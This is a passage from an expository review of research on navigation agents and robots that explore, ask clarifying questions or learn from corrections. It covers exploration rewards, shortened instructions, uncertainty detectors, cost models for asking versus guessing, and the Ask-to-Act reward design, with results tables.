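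To reduce walking, the agent stays where it is after each excursion instead of returning to its starting point. It works out its next choices from stored views and moves only when it needs to see somewhere new.

### Rewarding a look that changes the decision

The exploration policy first learns by imitation. Its teacher knows the shortest path and never needs to explore, so the policy copies the teacher's next few moves. This teaches it to look along the correct route, but not when it needs to look. The researchers use imitation only as a starting point.

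Actor-critic training then rewards useful excursions. A move along the route earns the number of metres by which it brings the agent closer to the goal, and stopping earns +3 in the right place and −3 elsewhere. The reward for exploring is a difference:

reward of the move chosen after looking − reward of the move the agent would have made before

The agent also loses 0.1 for each exploration step. Suppose it explores for two steps and then chooses a move that takes it two metres closer to the goal instead of one that takes it two metres farther away. It earns 4 − 0.2 = 3.8. If it explores and keeps its original choice, it receives only the penalty. The reward arrives at the next decision instead of at the end of the route, which avoids much of the difficulty agents have in learning the value of an early question. Calculating the reward requires the true distance to the goal, privileged information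 that is needed only during training.

Long excursions made training unstable because each change to the policy also changed what the agent found. So the researchers started with one-step excursions and gradually raised the limit to six steps, which made training about eight times faster.

### What exploration costs

A success rate doesn't measure how far the agent walked. Success weighted by path length (SPL) accounts for this by multiplying each success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path. An agent that walks 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5. The table gives results in unseen buildings and counts all the walking, including excursions.

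| Exploration | Success | Passed within 3 m of the goal | Path length | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 58% | 10.7 m | 48% |
| One step, in every direction | 54% | 71% | 35.7 m | 16% |
| One step, in chosen directions | 55% | 66% | 13.7 m | 42% |
| Up to four steps, in every direction | 60% | 89% | 58.8 m | 12% |
| Up to four steps, in chosen directions | 58% | 70% | 20.6 m | 40% |
| Up to six steps, in chosen directions | 58% | 73% | 23.6 m | 38% |

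When the agent could explore up to four steps in chosen directions, it succeeded on six more routes in every hundred but walked almost twice as far, about 165 extra metres for each additional success. Exploring only one step added about 100 metres of walking per additional success, and raising the limit from one step to four added about 230 metres for each further success. In familiar buildings, success rose from 62% to 70% and SPL fell from 59% to 52%.

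When the agent looked everywhere, it reached its destination in 89% of episodes but stopped there in only 60%. In the episodes where it reached the destination without stopping, it had failed to recognise the place, and more searching would not fix that.

Looking can also mislead. With a four-step limit, exploration corrected about 65% of the wrong moves the agent had been about to make, and spoiled about 11% of the right ones. If p is the chance that the original choice is wrong, and a correction gains as much as a spoiled move loses, looking improves the decision only when

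0.652p > 0.107(1 − p)

or when p is above about 14%. An agent that is 90% sure of its direction should keep walking, even if looking is free.

An agent that stays in one building can do much of its exploring in advance. When the researchers let the agent train in the test buildings beforehand, on routes with machine-written instructions, it succeeded on 70% of test routes with an average path of 9.9 metres. Without that training, it succeeded on 60% with an average path of 21.6 metres. Exploring in advance would suit a household robot, which could use what it learned for years, better than a delivery robot, which would have to explore each new building.

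### Shortening the same instruction level by level

Room-to-Room instructions are fairly detailed, so they are only a mild test of how agents handle vagueness. In *ULN*, Feng, Fu and colleagues (2022) made the test harder by having people shorten about 1,600 of the longest instructions in three stages. In one example, the original tells the agent to go straight, bear right, leave the room, turn left into the next room, turn right, pass a wall with holes in it and wait near some lockers. Level 1 omits the turns, and Level 2 also omits the wall. Level 3 keeps only the destination: "Go into the room next door and wait near the lockers."

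Other people then followed the instructions in an interactive view of the buildings. The table compares their success with that of two agents trained on full instructions, VLN-BERT and HAMT.

| Level | What remains | Average length in tokens | People | VLN-BERT | HAMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original | 38.6 | 86% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| 1 | The route without redundant detail | 27.3 | 82% | 50.2% | 56.4% |
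| 2 | Part of the route | 18.9 | 82% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| 3 | The destination | 8.7 | 75% | 32.7% | 35.1% |

The agents' Level 0 scores cover the whole Room-to-Room validation set for unseen buildings, so part of their drop at Level 1 may come from choosing the longest instructions. From Level 1 to Level 3, people lost 7 points, VLN-BERT lost 17.5 and HAMT lost 21.3. People compensated by exploring more, and their SPL fell from 68% to 58%. The short instructions are also realistic. When Feng and colleagues showed people a Level 3 instruction beside its original, 68% chose the short one as more practical in daily life.

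### A separate sub-network for short instructions

Training on a mixture of full and short instructions was a poor compromise. It raised VLN-BERT's success rate at Level 3 to 35.7% but lowered its success rate on the original instructions to 59.2%. Feng and colleagues instead gave the agent a second version of one of its parts, which it uses when an instruction names only a destination.

To find which part to retrain, the researchers trained one agent on full instructions and another on only the last sentence of each. They then replaced parts of the first agent with those of the second, one at a time, and measured success at Level 3. VLN-BERT improved most with a new text encoder, which turns words into numbers, and HAMT with new layers that combine words and images. The researchers retrained only that part of each network for short instructions, which added 25–38% more parameters.

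A small classifier chooses between the two versions. It averages the numerical codes of the words and labels the instruction as a route or a destination with 85% accuracy. Some of its errors are harmless. It treats a few short Level 2 instructions as destinations, but VLN-BERT's success at Level 2 was a point higher with the classifier than with the correct labels. The classifier has no information about the building, so it can't determine whether "wait near the lockers" fits one place there or several.

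### Looking ahead when a move seems doubtful

A further network estimates whether the agent's next move is wrong. Its input is the agent's score for each move and a record of which words the agent is attending to. Feng and colleagues trained it on instructions with random parts deleted, marking a step as uncertain whenever the agent's choice differed from the teacher's. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the agent tries its leading candidates and adds what it finds to their scores:

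new score of a move = β₀ + γβ₁ + γ²β₂ + …

Here β₀ is the move's original score, β₁ is the best score available one step later, and so on, while γ sets the weight of later steps. The formula allows for several steps, but the reported agents looked only one step ahead, with γ at 1.2. If the left door scores 2.0 and the right door 1.8, the agent would go left without looking ahead. If the best next move scores 0.5 behind the left door and 1.5 behind the right, the totals are 2.6 and 3.6, so it goes right.

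While exploring, the agent keeps its earlier memory of the journey unchanged. Otherwise it might treat the trial step as progress and attend to a later part of the instruction.

The next table gives VLN-BERT's success in unseen buildings, with SPL in brackets, on the complete set of shortened instructions.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLN-BERT | 50.8% (45.4%) | 44.1% (39.5%) | 32.7% (29.1%) |
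| With classifier and sub-network | 51.0% (45.6%) | 45.1% (40.4%) | 37.8% (33.5%) |
| With lookahead as well | 52.7% (36.9%) | 47.4% (32.5%) | 39.5% (25.6%) |

The reported 10% gain is relative to the original success rate. In the main comparison, which uses a sample weighted towards Level 3, VLN-BERT's success rate rose from 39.3% to 44.7% (a relative gain of 14%) and HAMT's rose from 41.7% to 44.6% (7%). HAMT's success rate fell from 56.4% to 55.5% at Level 1, but rose from 44.6% to 47.7% at Level 2 and from 35.1% to 39.5% at Level 3.

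At Level 3, most of VLN-BERT's improvement came from the sub-network, which requires no extra walking. In the main comparison, lookahead raised VLN-BERT's success rate by 2.4 percentage points but lengthened its average path from 13 to 23 metres, or about 420 extra metres per additional success. For HAMT, it added about 1,400 metres per additional success. On the original, detailed instructions, lookahead raised VLN-BERT's success rate from 61.6% to 62.8% but lowered HAMT's from 65.6% to 64.4%. Feng and colleagues did not use it for those instructions in their main tests, because their task does not encourage exploration when the route is fully described.

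Looking more often did not help much either. Compared with never looking, setting the uncertainty threshold to zero raised VLN-BERT's success rate on Level 3 routes from 37.8% to 38.0% but lowered its SPL from 33.5% to 9.2%. The timing of looks matters because errors accumulate. After its third mistake, the agent needed correcting at almost every step, so the researchers limited it to three looks per route.

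Feng and colleagues also tested the earlier exploring agent on the shortened instructions. It succeeded on 32.2% of routes in unseen buildings, compared with 24.6% for the non-exploring agent it was built on, so exploration still helped when instructions were vague. But the original VLN-BERT, which had large-scale pretraining, reached 39.3% without exploring, and its paths were about a third shorter.

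### Newer agents and the remaining gap

These success rates are out of date. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, trained the DUET agent on about 20 million machine-written instructions. The agent succeeded on 85% of routes in the Room-to-Room test set, with an SPL of 78%, while people succeeded on 86%, with an SPL of 76%. On the validation set for unseen buildings, *P3Nav* (2026) reports a success rate of 76% and an SPL of 65%, up from 58% and 40% for the 2020 exploring agent.

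Short instructions remain harder to follow. Wang and colleagues' agent succeeded on 61.4% of test routes in REVERIE, where instructions average 19 words and mostly name the goal. Their training method may contribute to the difference. It checks whether an agent can retrace the original route using each machine-written instruction, and rewrites the instruction if it can't. This removes errors, but probably also many of the vague instructions from which an agent could learn to search.

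Exploration has become part of ordinary navigation. Many agents now keep a map of every place they have visited or seen and can choose any of them as the next destination, as Huang, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026). Such an agent can back out of a wrong room without a separate exploration module. The paper's own agent also estimates how much of the instruction it has completed, so it doesn't repeat a "turn left" it has already carried out.

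A speaker can also supply more information at the start. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, the speaker gives a rough or exact location for the goal, and the system draws it as a red dot on the robot's camera image. On part of the continuous version of Room-to-Room, where the agent moves freely instead of between fixed points, the dot raised a basic agent's success rate from 34.4% to 52.3%. The full system still needs such a hint to work.

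### Detecting that part of the route is missing

Agents that explore still need to recognize when exploring isn't enough. *To Ask or Not to Ask?* describes a detector that compares the instruction with the agent's path so far and its proposed next move. If the detector labels the move uncertain, an oracle supplies the next move on the shortest path. Unlike the ULN classifier, the detector uses information about the building, which it gets from the path.

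The researchers trained the detector with two kinds of labels. The first kind marks a step as uncertain if the proposed move is wrong. The second kind uses a dataset that links each point on a route to the phrase describing it, and marks a step as uncertain if that phrase is missing from the instruction. The second kind is closer to what "underspecified" means, because an agent can make a wrong move even when the instruction is complete, or guess the right one when it isn't. The researchers also tried pre-training the detector to identify the words relevant to each move.

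The experiments tested the detectors with DUET in unseen buildings, using detailed instructions for half the routes and short ones for the rest. Precision is the share of flagged moves that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong moves that a detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | SPL with help | Detailed routes with a request | Short routes with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
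| Calibrated confidence threshold, as in KnowNo | 36.5% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Uncertainty network, as in ULN | 72.0% | 11.1% | 52.1% | 28% | 33% |
| Path comparison, pre-trained, wrong-move labels | 63.1% | 17.5% | 58.1% | 40% | 46% |
| Path comparison, missing-phrase labels | 37.6% | 39.1% | 75.2% | 26% | 79% |

Without help, DUET's SPL was 54.5% with detailed instructions and 47.4% with short ones. An agent that detects its need for help with low recall goes down wrong corridors without asking, and one with low precision interrupts a person when it was about to act correctly.

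The researchers favour the last detector because its precision and recall are nearly equal. That is a weak criterion, since a detector with 5% for both would also meet it. With the calibrated threshold, the agent asked for help at almost every step, so the precision of 36.5% is close to the share of all proposed moves that were wrong. The last detector's precision was 37.6%, so it was hardly better at picking out wrong moves than choosing steps at random.

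The two errors can be put on a common scale. For every 100 wrong moves, the calibrated threshold makes about 271 requests and misses one wrong move. The missing-phrase detector makes 104 requests and misses 61, while the pre-trained one makes 28 and misses 82. If a missed wrong move does as much harm as three or more requests, asking at almost every step costs least. If it does less harm, one of the detectors that seldom ask is cheaper. The missing-phrase detector is never the cheapest. (The comparison is rough, because each request also changes the route and therefore the number of mistakes left to find.)

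The missing-phrase detector was better at telling short routes from detailed ones, which the others barely distinguished. It asked for help on 79% of the short routes and only 26% of the detailed ones. HAMT gave a similar split of 79% and 27%. The detector may partly have learned the style of the shortened sentences, since it trained on a mixture of full and short instructions like the one in the test.

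### Two rooms that both fit

Looking through two doors can show an agent which one leads to a bedroom, but if both do, it can't show which bedroom the speaker meant. *To Ask or Not to Ask?* includes a test route with this problem. The short instruction is "Go into the room with the French doors", and at the fourth step the agent sees two such rooms. With the ULN-style detector, the agent confidently walked into the nearer one, which was wrong. Lookahead would have found French doors in both rooms and raised both scores by about the same amount. The original instruction identified the right room by mentioning stairs and a rail, but the short version left them out.

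With the pre-trained detector, the agent asked for help twice and reached the right room. The oracle knew the destination but told the agent only where to step next, so the agent arrived without learning why the speaker wanted that room rather than the other. Current agents can also miss the difference between failing to find a landmark and not knowing which room the speaker means. In *Fast-SmartWay* (2025), a language model raises the same flag whether the instruction is ambiguous, the goal is unclear or the view contradicts what the agent expected, and then recommends a new heading. Changing heading could help the agent find the pool outside the bathroom, but not work out which bedroom to enter.

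## Acting first and being corrected

A robot that can't tell by looking which of two matching rooms the speaker means can enter one and see whether the speaker objects, instead of asking. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, trained a simulated robot arm to use such objections. In one of their examples, the instructor says "reach the cuboid" when a red and a blue cuboid are on the table. The arm goes to the red one, the instructor adds "sorry, the blue cuboid", and the arm changes course.

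If the speaker is watching when the robot touches an object, the touch works much like a yes/no question. The speaker stays silent if the guess was right and corrects the robot if it was wrong. Corrections also catch mistakes that questions would miss, because a robot that confidently misreads an instruction has no reason to ask about it.

### Four tasks and three kinds of misunderstanding

The arm has seven joints and works at a table with two or three objects on it. *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics* (Röder, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends the study, describes its four tasks. Reaching an object only requires touching it, and pushing requires moving it between 2.5 and 7.5 cm. Grasping means holding the object between both fingers of the gripper, and lifting means raising it by up to 10 cm.

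A small grammar generates the instructions. Each has a verb, the word "the" and a description that gives the object's colour, its shape or both, as in "push the red object". Corrections usually start with "sorry", "actually" or "no" and then describe the target. They can also rule out a distractor, as in "not the green cuboid". When the arm is learning several tasks at once, a correction can change the action instead, as in "actually, lift it".

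| Misunderstanding | Instruction | Problem | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "reach the cuboid" | There are two cuboids | "sorry, the blue cuboid" |
| Lack of common ground | "reach the azure cuboid" | The robot doesn't know the word "azure" | "actually, the blue cuboid" |
| Slip of the tongue | "reach the red cuboid" | The speaker meant the blue one | "actually, the blue" |

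When a speaker names the wrong object by a slip of the tongue, even a perfect listener has no reason to ask which object was meant, because the instruction fits exactly one. The listener can learn of the mistake only from a correction.

### The correction as a second goal

The instructor is a program that knows the target and detects when the arm interacts with a distractor. It then adds a correction to the end of the instruction, so the policy's input changes from "reach the cuboid" to "reach the cuboid, sorry, the blue cuboid". The original words have to stay because many corrections are incomplete. "Not the red one" identifies the blue cuboid only if the input still contains the word "cuboid", and "actually, the blue" contains neither a verb nor a shape.

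Half of the training episodes include a misunderstanding. The other half are ordinary, which lets the arm learn to follow simple instructions. An episode contains at most one correction and lasts up to 100 steps, twice the usual limit. The reward is 0 when the arm has met the current goal and −1 at every other step, so the only penalty for a wrong guess is one point for each extra step it causes.

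Röder and Eppe trained the arm with soft actor-critic, a learning method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. A recurrent network reads the instruction word by word and passes a numerical summary to the actor and the critic. The arm also receives the exact position, colour and shape of every object, so it never has to search for them. It cannot ask questions, so the study can't show whether correction works better than asking.

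### How often corrections succeeded

With two objects on the table, a correction always means "the other one", so following it takes hardly any language understanding. Three objects are a better test, and with three the arm needed millions of steps on the push task before its success rate exceeded what it could achieve on ordinary instructions alone. Corrections that ruled out an object were slightly harder to learn than those that named the target.

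The overall success rate S is hard to interpret because it combines both kinds of episode. If P is the success rate in ordinary episodes and C is the rate in episodes with a misunderstanding, then

S = (P + C) / 2

Since P can't exceed 1, C must be at least 2S − 1. With an overall rate of 0.5, the arm may therefore have solved none of the misunderstandings, while a rate of 0.7 means it solved at least 40% of them.

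By this measure, the original approach did poorly in the thesis. Soft actor-critic never passed 0.5 on the reach task with three objects and got to only about 0.15 on the push task. Röder's improved version, LCDroQ, passed 0.5 on both. It randomly switches off parts of the critic networks so that their reward estimates vary, and this variation represents the critic's uncertainty about whether a correction will come. The spread of the estimates fell sharply about ten steps into an episode, when the correction arrived. Röder also suggests that the arm learns to favour positions from which it can easily reverse a mistake, but this is an interpretation of the higher success rates.

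A further extension turns failures into training examples. Suppose the instruction is "push the red cube" and the arm pushes the blue one. The episode fails, but it would have succeeded if the instructor had added "no, the blue cube". After a failed episode, a model trained on the arm's successful episodes generates such a correction, and the arm learns from the relabelled episode. The table shows results for the push task after up to 100 million steps.

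| Training method | Overall success | Lowest possible success with misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| LCDroQ alone | 0.4 | 0 |
| Instructor relabels failures, without corrections | Almost 0.2 | 0 |
| Arm's own model relabels failures | Over 0.6 | Over 0.2 |
| The same, with a transformer as the model | Up to 1.0 | Up to 1.0 |

The arm's own relabelling helped more than the instructor's because only the arm's model could produce examples with corrections. The arm still mostly failed at harder tasks, with overall success of at most about 0.2 for grasping and lifting, and about 0.3 for reaching when Röder added more colours. At such low rates, the arm often fails even without a misunderstanding, so the results provide little evidence about corrections.

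### Undoing the mistake before starting again

A correction often arrives when the robot is partway through the wrong task. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by letting two pretrained robot policies begin a simulated task, then changing the request after three short sequences of movements, as in "the milk, not the butter". A reasoning model wrote a new instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", instead of adding the correction to the old one. Röder's thesis had suggested a similar use of language models.

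| Change of request | Fast-WAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|
| New task, corrected instruction only | 7% | 20% |
| New task, after undoing the movement | 91% | 100% |
| New object, corrected instruction only | 71% | 47% |
| New object, after undoing the movement | 100% | 100% |

To undo its movement, the robot opens its gripper and carries out its previous commands in reverse. This returns it to a position the policy has learned to start from and requires no extra training. The low success rates without undoing show that a robot can fail even with the right instruction because of where it ended up after following the wrong one.

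Reversing the commands only retraces the robot's own movements. If the robot has knocked over an open milk carton, moving its arm back won't undo the spill.

### When a guess costs less than a question

Guessing is a good choice when a wrong action is cheap and reversible and the speaker is likely to notice it. Suppose a question costs 3 and always gets the right answer. A mistake that the speaker notices costs 4, which covers the correction, the undoing and the second attempt. A mistake that nobody notices costs 20. If p is the chance that the guess is right and w is the chance that the speaker notices a wrong one, guessing costs on average

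(1 − p) · [4w + 20(1 − w)]

With two equally likely cuboids and a speaker who notices every mistake, this is ½ × 4 = 2, so the robot should guess. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Situation | Guess first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Two cuboids, and the speaker notices every mistake | 2 | 3 |
| The same, but the speaker notices 80% of mistakes | 3.6 | 3 |
| Three cuboids, and the correction names the target | 2.7 | 3 |
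| Three cuboids, and the correction is only "not that one" | 4 | 3 |
| Two cuboids, and a mistake can't be undone (cost 20) | 10 | 3 |
| The same, but the robot is 90% sure of its guess | 2 | 3 |

Guessing between two cuboids is worthwhile only if the speaker notices at least 87.5% of mistakes. This is hard to meet in a home, where people usually send a robot on an errand so that they can do something else. The speaker also spends time watching when the robot guesses correctly. In the top row, asking is better if watching carries a penalty of more than 1 for the speaker.

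People can also give poor answers. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this in a model of a robot that has failed at a task and must decide whether to try its own fix or ask a person what went wrong. The right fix costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If p is now the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the average costs are

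acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask if p is below about 0.59. This threshold depends heavily on how easily the robot can reverse a wrong fix. If a wrong fix added less than 3.75, asking would never be worthwhile, even for a robot whose diagnosis was always wrong. As this amount grows, the threshold rises towards 0.94 but never passes it, because the person's answer may also be wrong.

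Pathak and Krishna gave these costs to small open models that process images and text. The models asked questions at about the same rate when the cost of a question changed fourfold, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. A designer would therefore do better to measure a model's accuracy and calculate the threshold than to let the model decide whether to ask.

### Planning for a correction

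Most methods for deciding when to ask assume that the exchange ends when the agent acts. In *Value of Information* (2026), for example, the agent asks as long as the expected benefit of a question exceeds the penalty for asking it, then commits to an action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) allows for the user to respond to the action. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists what the user might want and simulates the user's reaction to each option. The value of acting then includes what the agent could achieve after a correction, minus a penalty for that correction.

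One experiment tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. In one version the agent's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, even counting the corrections, while the competing methods all needed more. However, a wrong answer to a factual question does no damage, so this test favours acting first. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, like the short-sighted agent in the cup example.

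People often rely on correction too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations in which an architect told a builder how to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. The builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. In one case the architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder acted on the wrong block, and the architect replied, "not the one you just placed". The builder fixed it and asked, "like that?" Guessing suits this game because the architect can see the structure and blocks are easy to remove. But one builder who misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" had to redo a lot of work. Builders were more willing to ask when an instruction left out a colour or an orientation.

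People become more cautious when a mistake would do more damage, though perhaps less than they should. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people rated how likely they would be to act or ask in imagined situations. In one, a friend wants a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen that may have several. Having more than one option raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised it by only about 4.5.

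### When the correction is wrong

Röder's robot arm learns that every correction is true, but a real speaker can be mistaken. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent that treats a correction as a hypothesis until its observations support or contradict it, or until it has actively checked. This makes sense for claims about the world, such as "no, it's in the drawer", because the robot can open the drawer and look. But the robot should accept a correction about what the speaker wants, such as "no, I want the blue one", because it can't check that against anything in the room.

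## Training a robot to search and then ask: Ask-to-Act

Acting before asking works well when every object is within reach on a table. In a home, a robot that guesses wrong may have to carry a cup back to another room and start again. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to find the objects that could match a request, ask which one the person wants, and then fetch it.

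The Ask-to-Act task closely resembles the cup errand. A person wants a particular green cup but says only, "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table." The robot starts at a random spot and has seen almost nothing of the home. As it searches, it finds two red cups, a white one and two green ones. Under the rules of VNLA and HANNA, any of the five would count as correct, but in Ask-to-Act the robot must bring the one the person wants and should identify it with as few questions as possible.

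### Five kinds of ambiguity

The candidates in an errand can differ in five ways.

| What tells the candidates apart | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute | A blue shoe, a white shoe and an orange shoe |
| Place | Red cups on the light table, the dark table and the kitchen counter |
| Size | A large red bowl and a small red bowl |
| Attribute and place | A red and a yellow bowl on the dark table, a blue and a red bowl on the light table |
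| Size, with attribute or place | Blue and white shoes, large and small, on the cabinet and the sofa |

The robot can ask yes/no questions in three forms: "Is it the red cup?", "Is it on the kitchen counter?" and "Is it the large one?" The language model Llama-3 answers them using a list of every object in the home and the identity of the target.

These forms limit how fast the robot can narrow down the candidates. With the four bowls listed in the table, asking whether the bowl is on the light table rules out two, and a question about colour distinguishes the other two. Four cups of different colours on the same table are harder to tell apart, because the robot can't ask whether the cup is "red or white". It has to go through the colours one at a time, which is the slower method in the earlier cup example.

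The researchers used 63 simulated home scenes for training and 20 for testing. The 42 object categories cover 14 kinds of household item, such as cups, shoes and vases, mostly in three colours each. One test, "unseen scenes", has new arrangements of furniture and objects but familiar kinds of errand. The other, "unseen tasks", also requires more questions than the training errands. For example, a robot that practised telling two objects apart by colour may have to distinguish three or four.

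### From pictures and answers to an action

The policy is a version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that processes images and text. It has only 0.5 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the resources to train a larger one by reinforcement learning. At each step the policy receives the instruction, what the robot has seen and done so far, and the person's answers, so a "no" from many steps ago is still in the input when the robot reaches the next cup.

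A long series of images would normally be too much input for such a small model. LLaVA-OneVision turns one image into 729 tokens, the units of a language model's input, so 32 images would take up about 23,000 tokens. An extra network compresses each image to four tokens, for a total of 128.

The model then writes its next action as text, either a question or one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to the coffee table, picking up an apple or placing an object in the sink. The simulator carries out the skill, so the model doesn't have to control the robot's joints.

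Writing actions as text makes reinforcement learning harder, because almost everything the model could write is meaningless to the robot. "Pick red bowl" takes three tokens. The model's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens, so there are about 3.5 quadrillion possible three-token outputs, and only a few are valid. The researchers block every token that can't continue a valid skill or question. After "pick", for example, the model can only write the name of an object.

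Questions are also longer than skills, which would lower their probability, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a three-token skill gets 0.51 and a nine-token question gets 0.13. Ramrakhya and colleagues instead average the tokens' log-probabilities, which gives both texts the equivalent of 0.8. This made training more stable.

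### The reward, term by term

At each step the robot receives

reward = 10·S + 2.5·G + q·U − 0.05·X − 0.01

The four capital letters are each 1 if a condition holds at that step and 0 otherwise:

- S means that the robot has completed the errand.
- G means that it has completed a subgoal, such as finding the cups, picking up the right one or reaching the coffee table.
- U means that it has asked a useful question. The value q is 1 divided by the number of questions the errand requires, so useful questions earn at most 1 per errand.
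- X means that it has asked a question beyond its budget. By default, the budget is the minimum number the errand requires.

The last term takes away 0.01 at every step, so that the robot doesn't dawdle.

Deciding which questions are useful is the hard part. If four cups stand on the same table and the person has said that it isn't the red one, "Is it the blue cup?" narrows the options, but "Is it on the table?" doesn't. Ramrakhya and colleagues argue that nobody could write a program to make such judgements, so they had Llama-3 make them in advance. For each errand, they gave it a text listing the furniture, the position of every object and the target. It then wrote the sequences of questions that would lead to the target, along with the subgoals. During training, a question earns the reward if it fits one of those sequences.

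This privileged information reaches the robot only through its rewards and the answers to its questions. The robot has to form each question from what it has seen, so it can't learn to depend on facts it won't have later.

The set of permitted questions was small enough for the researchers to prepare all the answers and marks before training. Otherwise they would have had to run a large language model alongside the simulator for 50 million steps. They did not establish how accurate the marks need to be, and they expect accuracy to drop once a robot can ask any question.

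On an errand with two necessary questions and four subgoals, a perfect run earns 10 for success, 10 for the subgoals and 1 for the questions, minus a small penalty for each step. The questions account for less than a twentieth of the total, but the robot receives that reward as soon as it asks, even if it then delivers nothing. This gives it a reason, early in training, to keep asking until it learns to use the answers.

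### Which rewards taught the robot to ask

The researchers also trained the same model with simpler rewards and, in one case, with the full reward but no ability to ask questions. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum number required.

| Training | Success, unseen scenes | Question ratio, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0 | 0% |
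| Reward for subgoals | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% |
| Full reward, questions disabled | 33.7% | 0 | 22.4% |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% |
| No training: random candidate, perfect delivery | 37.3% | – | 23.7% |

When rewarded only for success, the robot never completed an errand or asked a question, as one would expect when the reward comes so long after the question that made it possible.

The agent trained with the subgoal reward asked more questions than any other agent in the table, yet did no better than picking a candidate at random. Either its questions were uninformative or it didn't use the answers. Asking many questions is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to clarify instructions.

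The agent that couldn't ask also performed close to chance, although it was trained with the rest of the full reward. This confirms that the errands contain no hidden clues to the target, so only the person's answers could identify it.

The rise from 34.9% to 89.8% may be due partly to the robot learning to search, and not only to the reward for useful questions. The simpler reward was given only for steps towards the target itself, such as going to the right cup and picking it up. In the full version, Llama-3's subgoals also include searching for all the cups. No experiment separates the effect of rewarding search from the effect of rewarding useful questions.

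Later work has used language models to judge questions in text conversations, where the agent has no home to search. In *SpeakRL* (2025), one model learns to handle requests such as an incomplete restaurant booking, while another scores the quality of each clarification question it asks. The trained model's success rate was 80% higher than its starting model's and about 5% higher than Claude Sonnet 4's.

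### The cost of an incomplete view

Ramrakhya and colleagues compared their robot with several versions of GPT-4o, which they prompted but did not train. Some versions received a written description of the home instead of camera images. The description covered either the whole home from the start or only what the robot had seen so far. "With examples" means the prompt included worked examples of how to search and ask.

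| Agent | View of the home | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Complete text | 56.1% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o with examples | Complete text | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o with examples | Partial text | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | Camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Small model, supervised fine-tuning | Camera images | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | Camera images | 89.8% | 65.2% |

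Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of partial observability unusually well. Both rows use the same model, examples and permitted questions, and both descriptions are free of errors such as mistaking a bowl for a cup. The only difference is that the agent in the third row has to explore to gather information, which lowered success by 34.4 percentage points in unseen scenes and 45.5 in unseen tasks.

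So an agent can be nearly perfect at choosing questions when it has a full list of candidates, yet fail half the time when it has to compile the list itself. The paper doesn't break down the failures, but one likely cause is that the agent starts asking too soon. If it has found two of four cups and the person says no to both, it has used two questions and still has to search. The question ratio rose from 2.3 to 3.2 in unseen scenes, which is consistent with this. Worse, the agent might find one red cup, hear that the person wants a red cup, and deliver it without knowing that there is another in the kitchen.

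The search was also fairly easy. The robot moves by naming a piece of furniture, and the example home in one of the prompts has only seven: two tables, a chair, a sofa, a TV stand, a cabinet and a sink. No objects are behind doors or inside drawers. In a real house, the drop in performance from complete to partial information could well be larger.

GPT-4o did much worse with camera images than with partial text, but this doesn't show how much harder seeing is, because the camera prompt also had no worked examples. With complete text, adding those examples raised success by 40 points or more. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably do much better with any of these prompts.

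### Why imitation fell behind

The supervised agent is the fairest comparison for reinforcement learning, because it started from the same small model and also used camera images. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate about 40,000 successful example runs. In these runs, a program explored the home until it had seen all the furniture, a language model wrote the questions, and a planner delivered the object.

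This teacher both searches and asks, so it avoids the main fault of a teacher that only follows the shortest path. The student's success rate was still about 42 percentage points lower than the trained robot's in unseen scenes and 31 points lower in unseen tasks. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that the student asked too few questions. Its question ratio on unseen tasks was 0.8, which means it asked fewer than the minimum number of questions on average.

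The way the researchers made the examples may explain this. The language model that wrote the questions had access to the target's identity. If its first question usually named the target ("Is it the green cup?"), few examples would show the robot hearing "no" and having to ask another question. A robot trained on these examples could learn to ask such questions, but it wouldn't know which object to name. The paper doesn't report how often the first question named the target. Training by trial and error avoids this problem because the robot hears "no" whenever it guesses wrong.

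### Two and a half times as many questions as necessary

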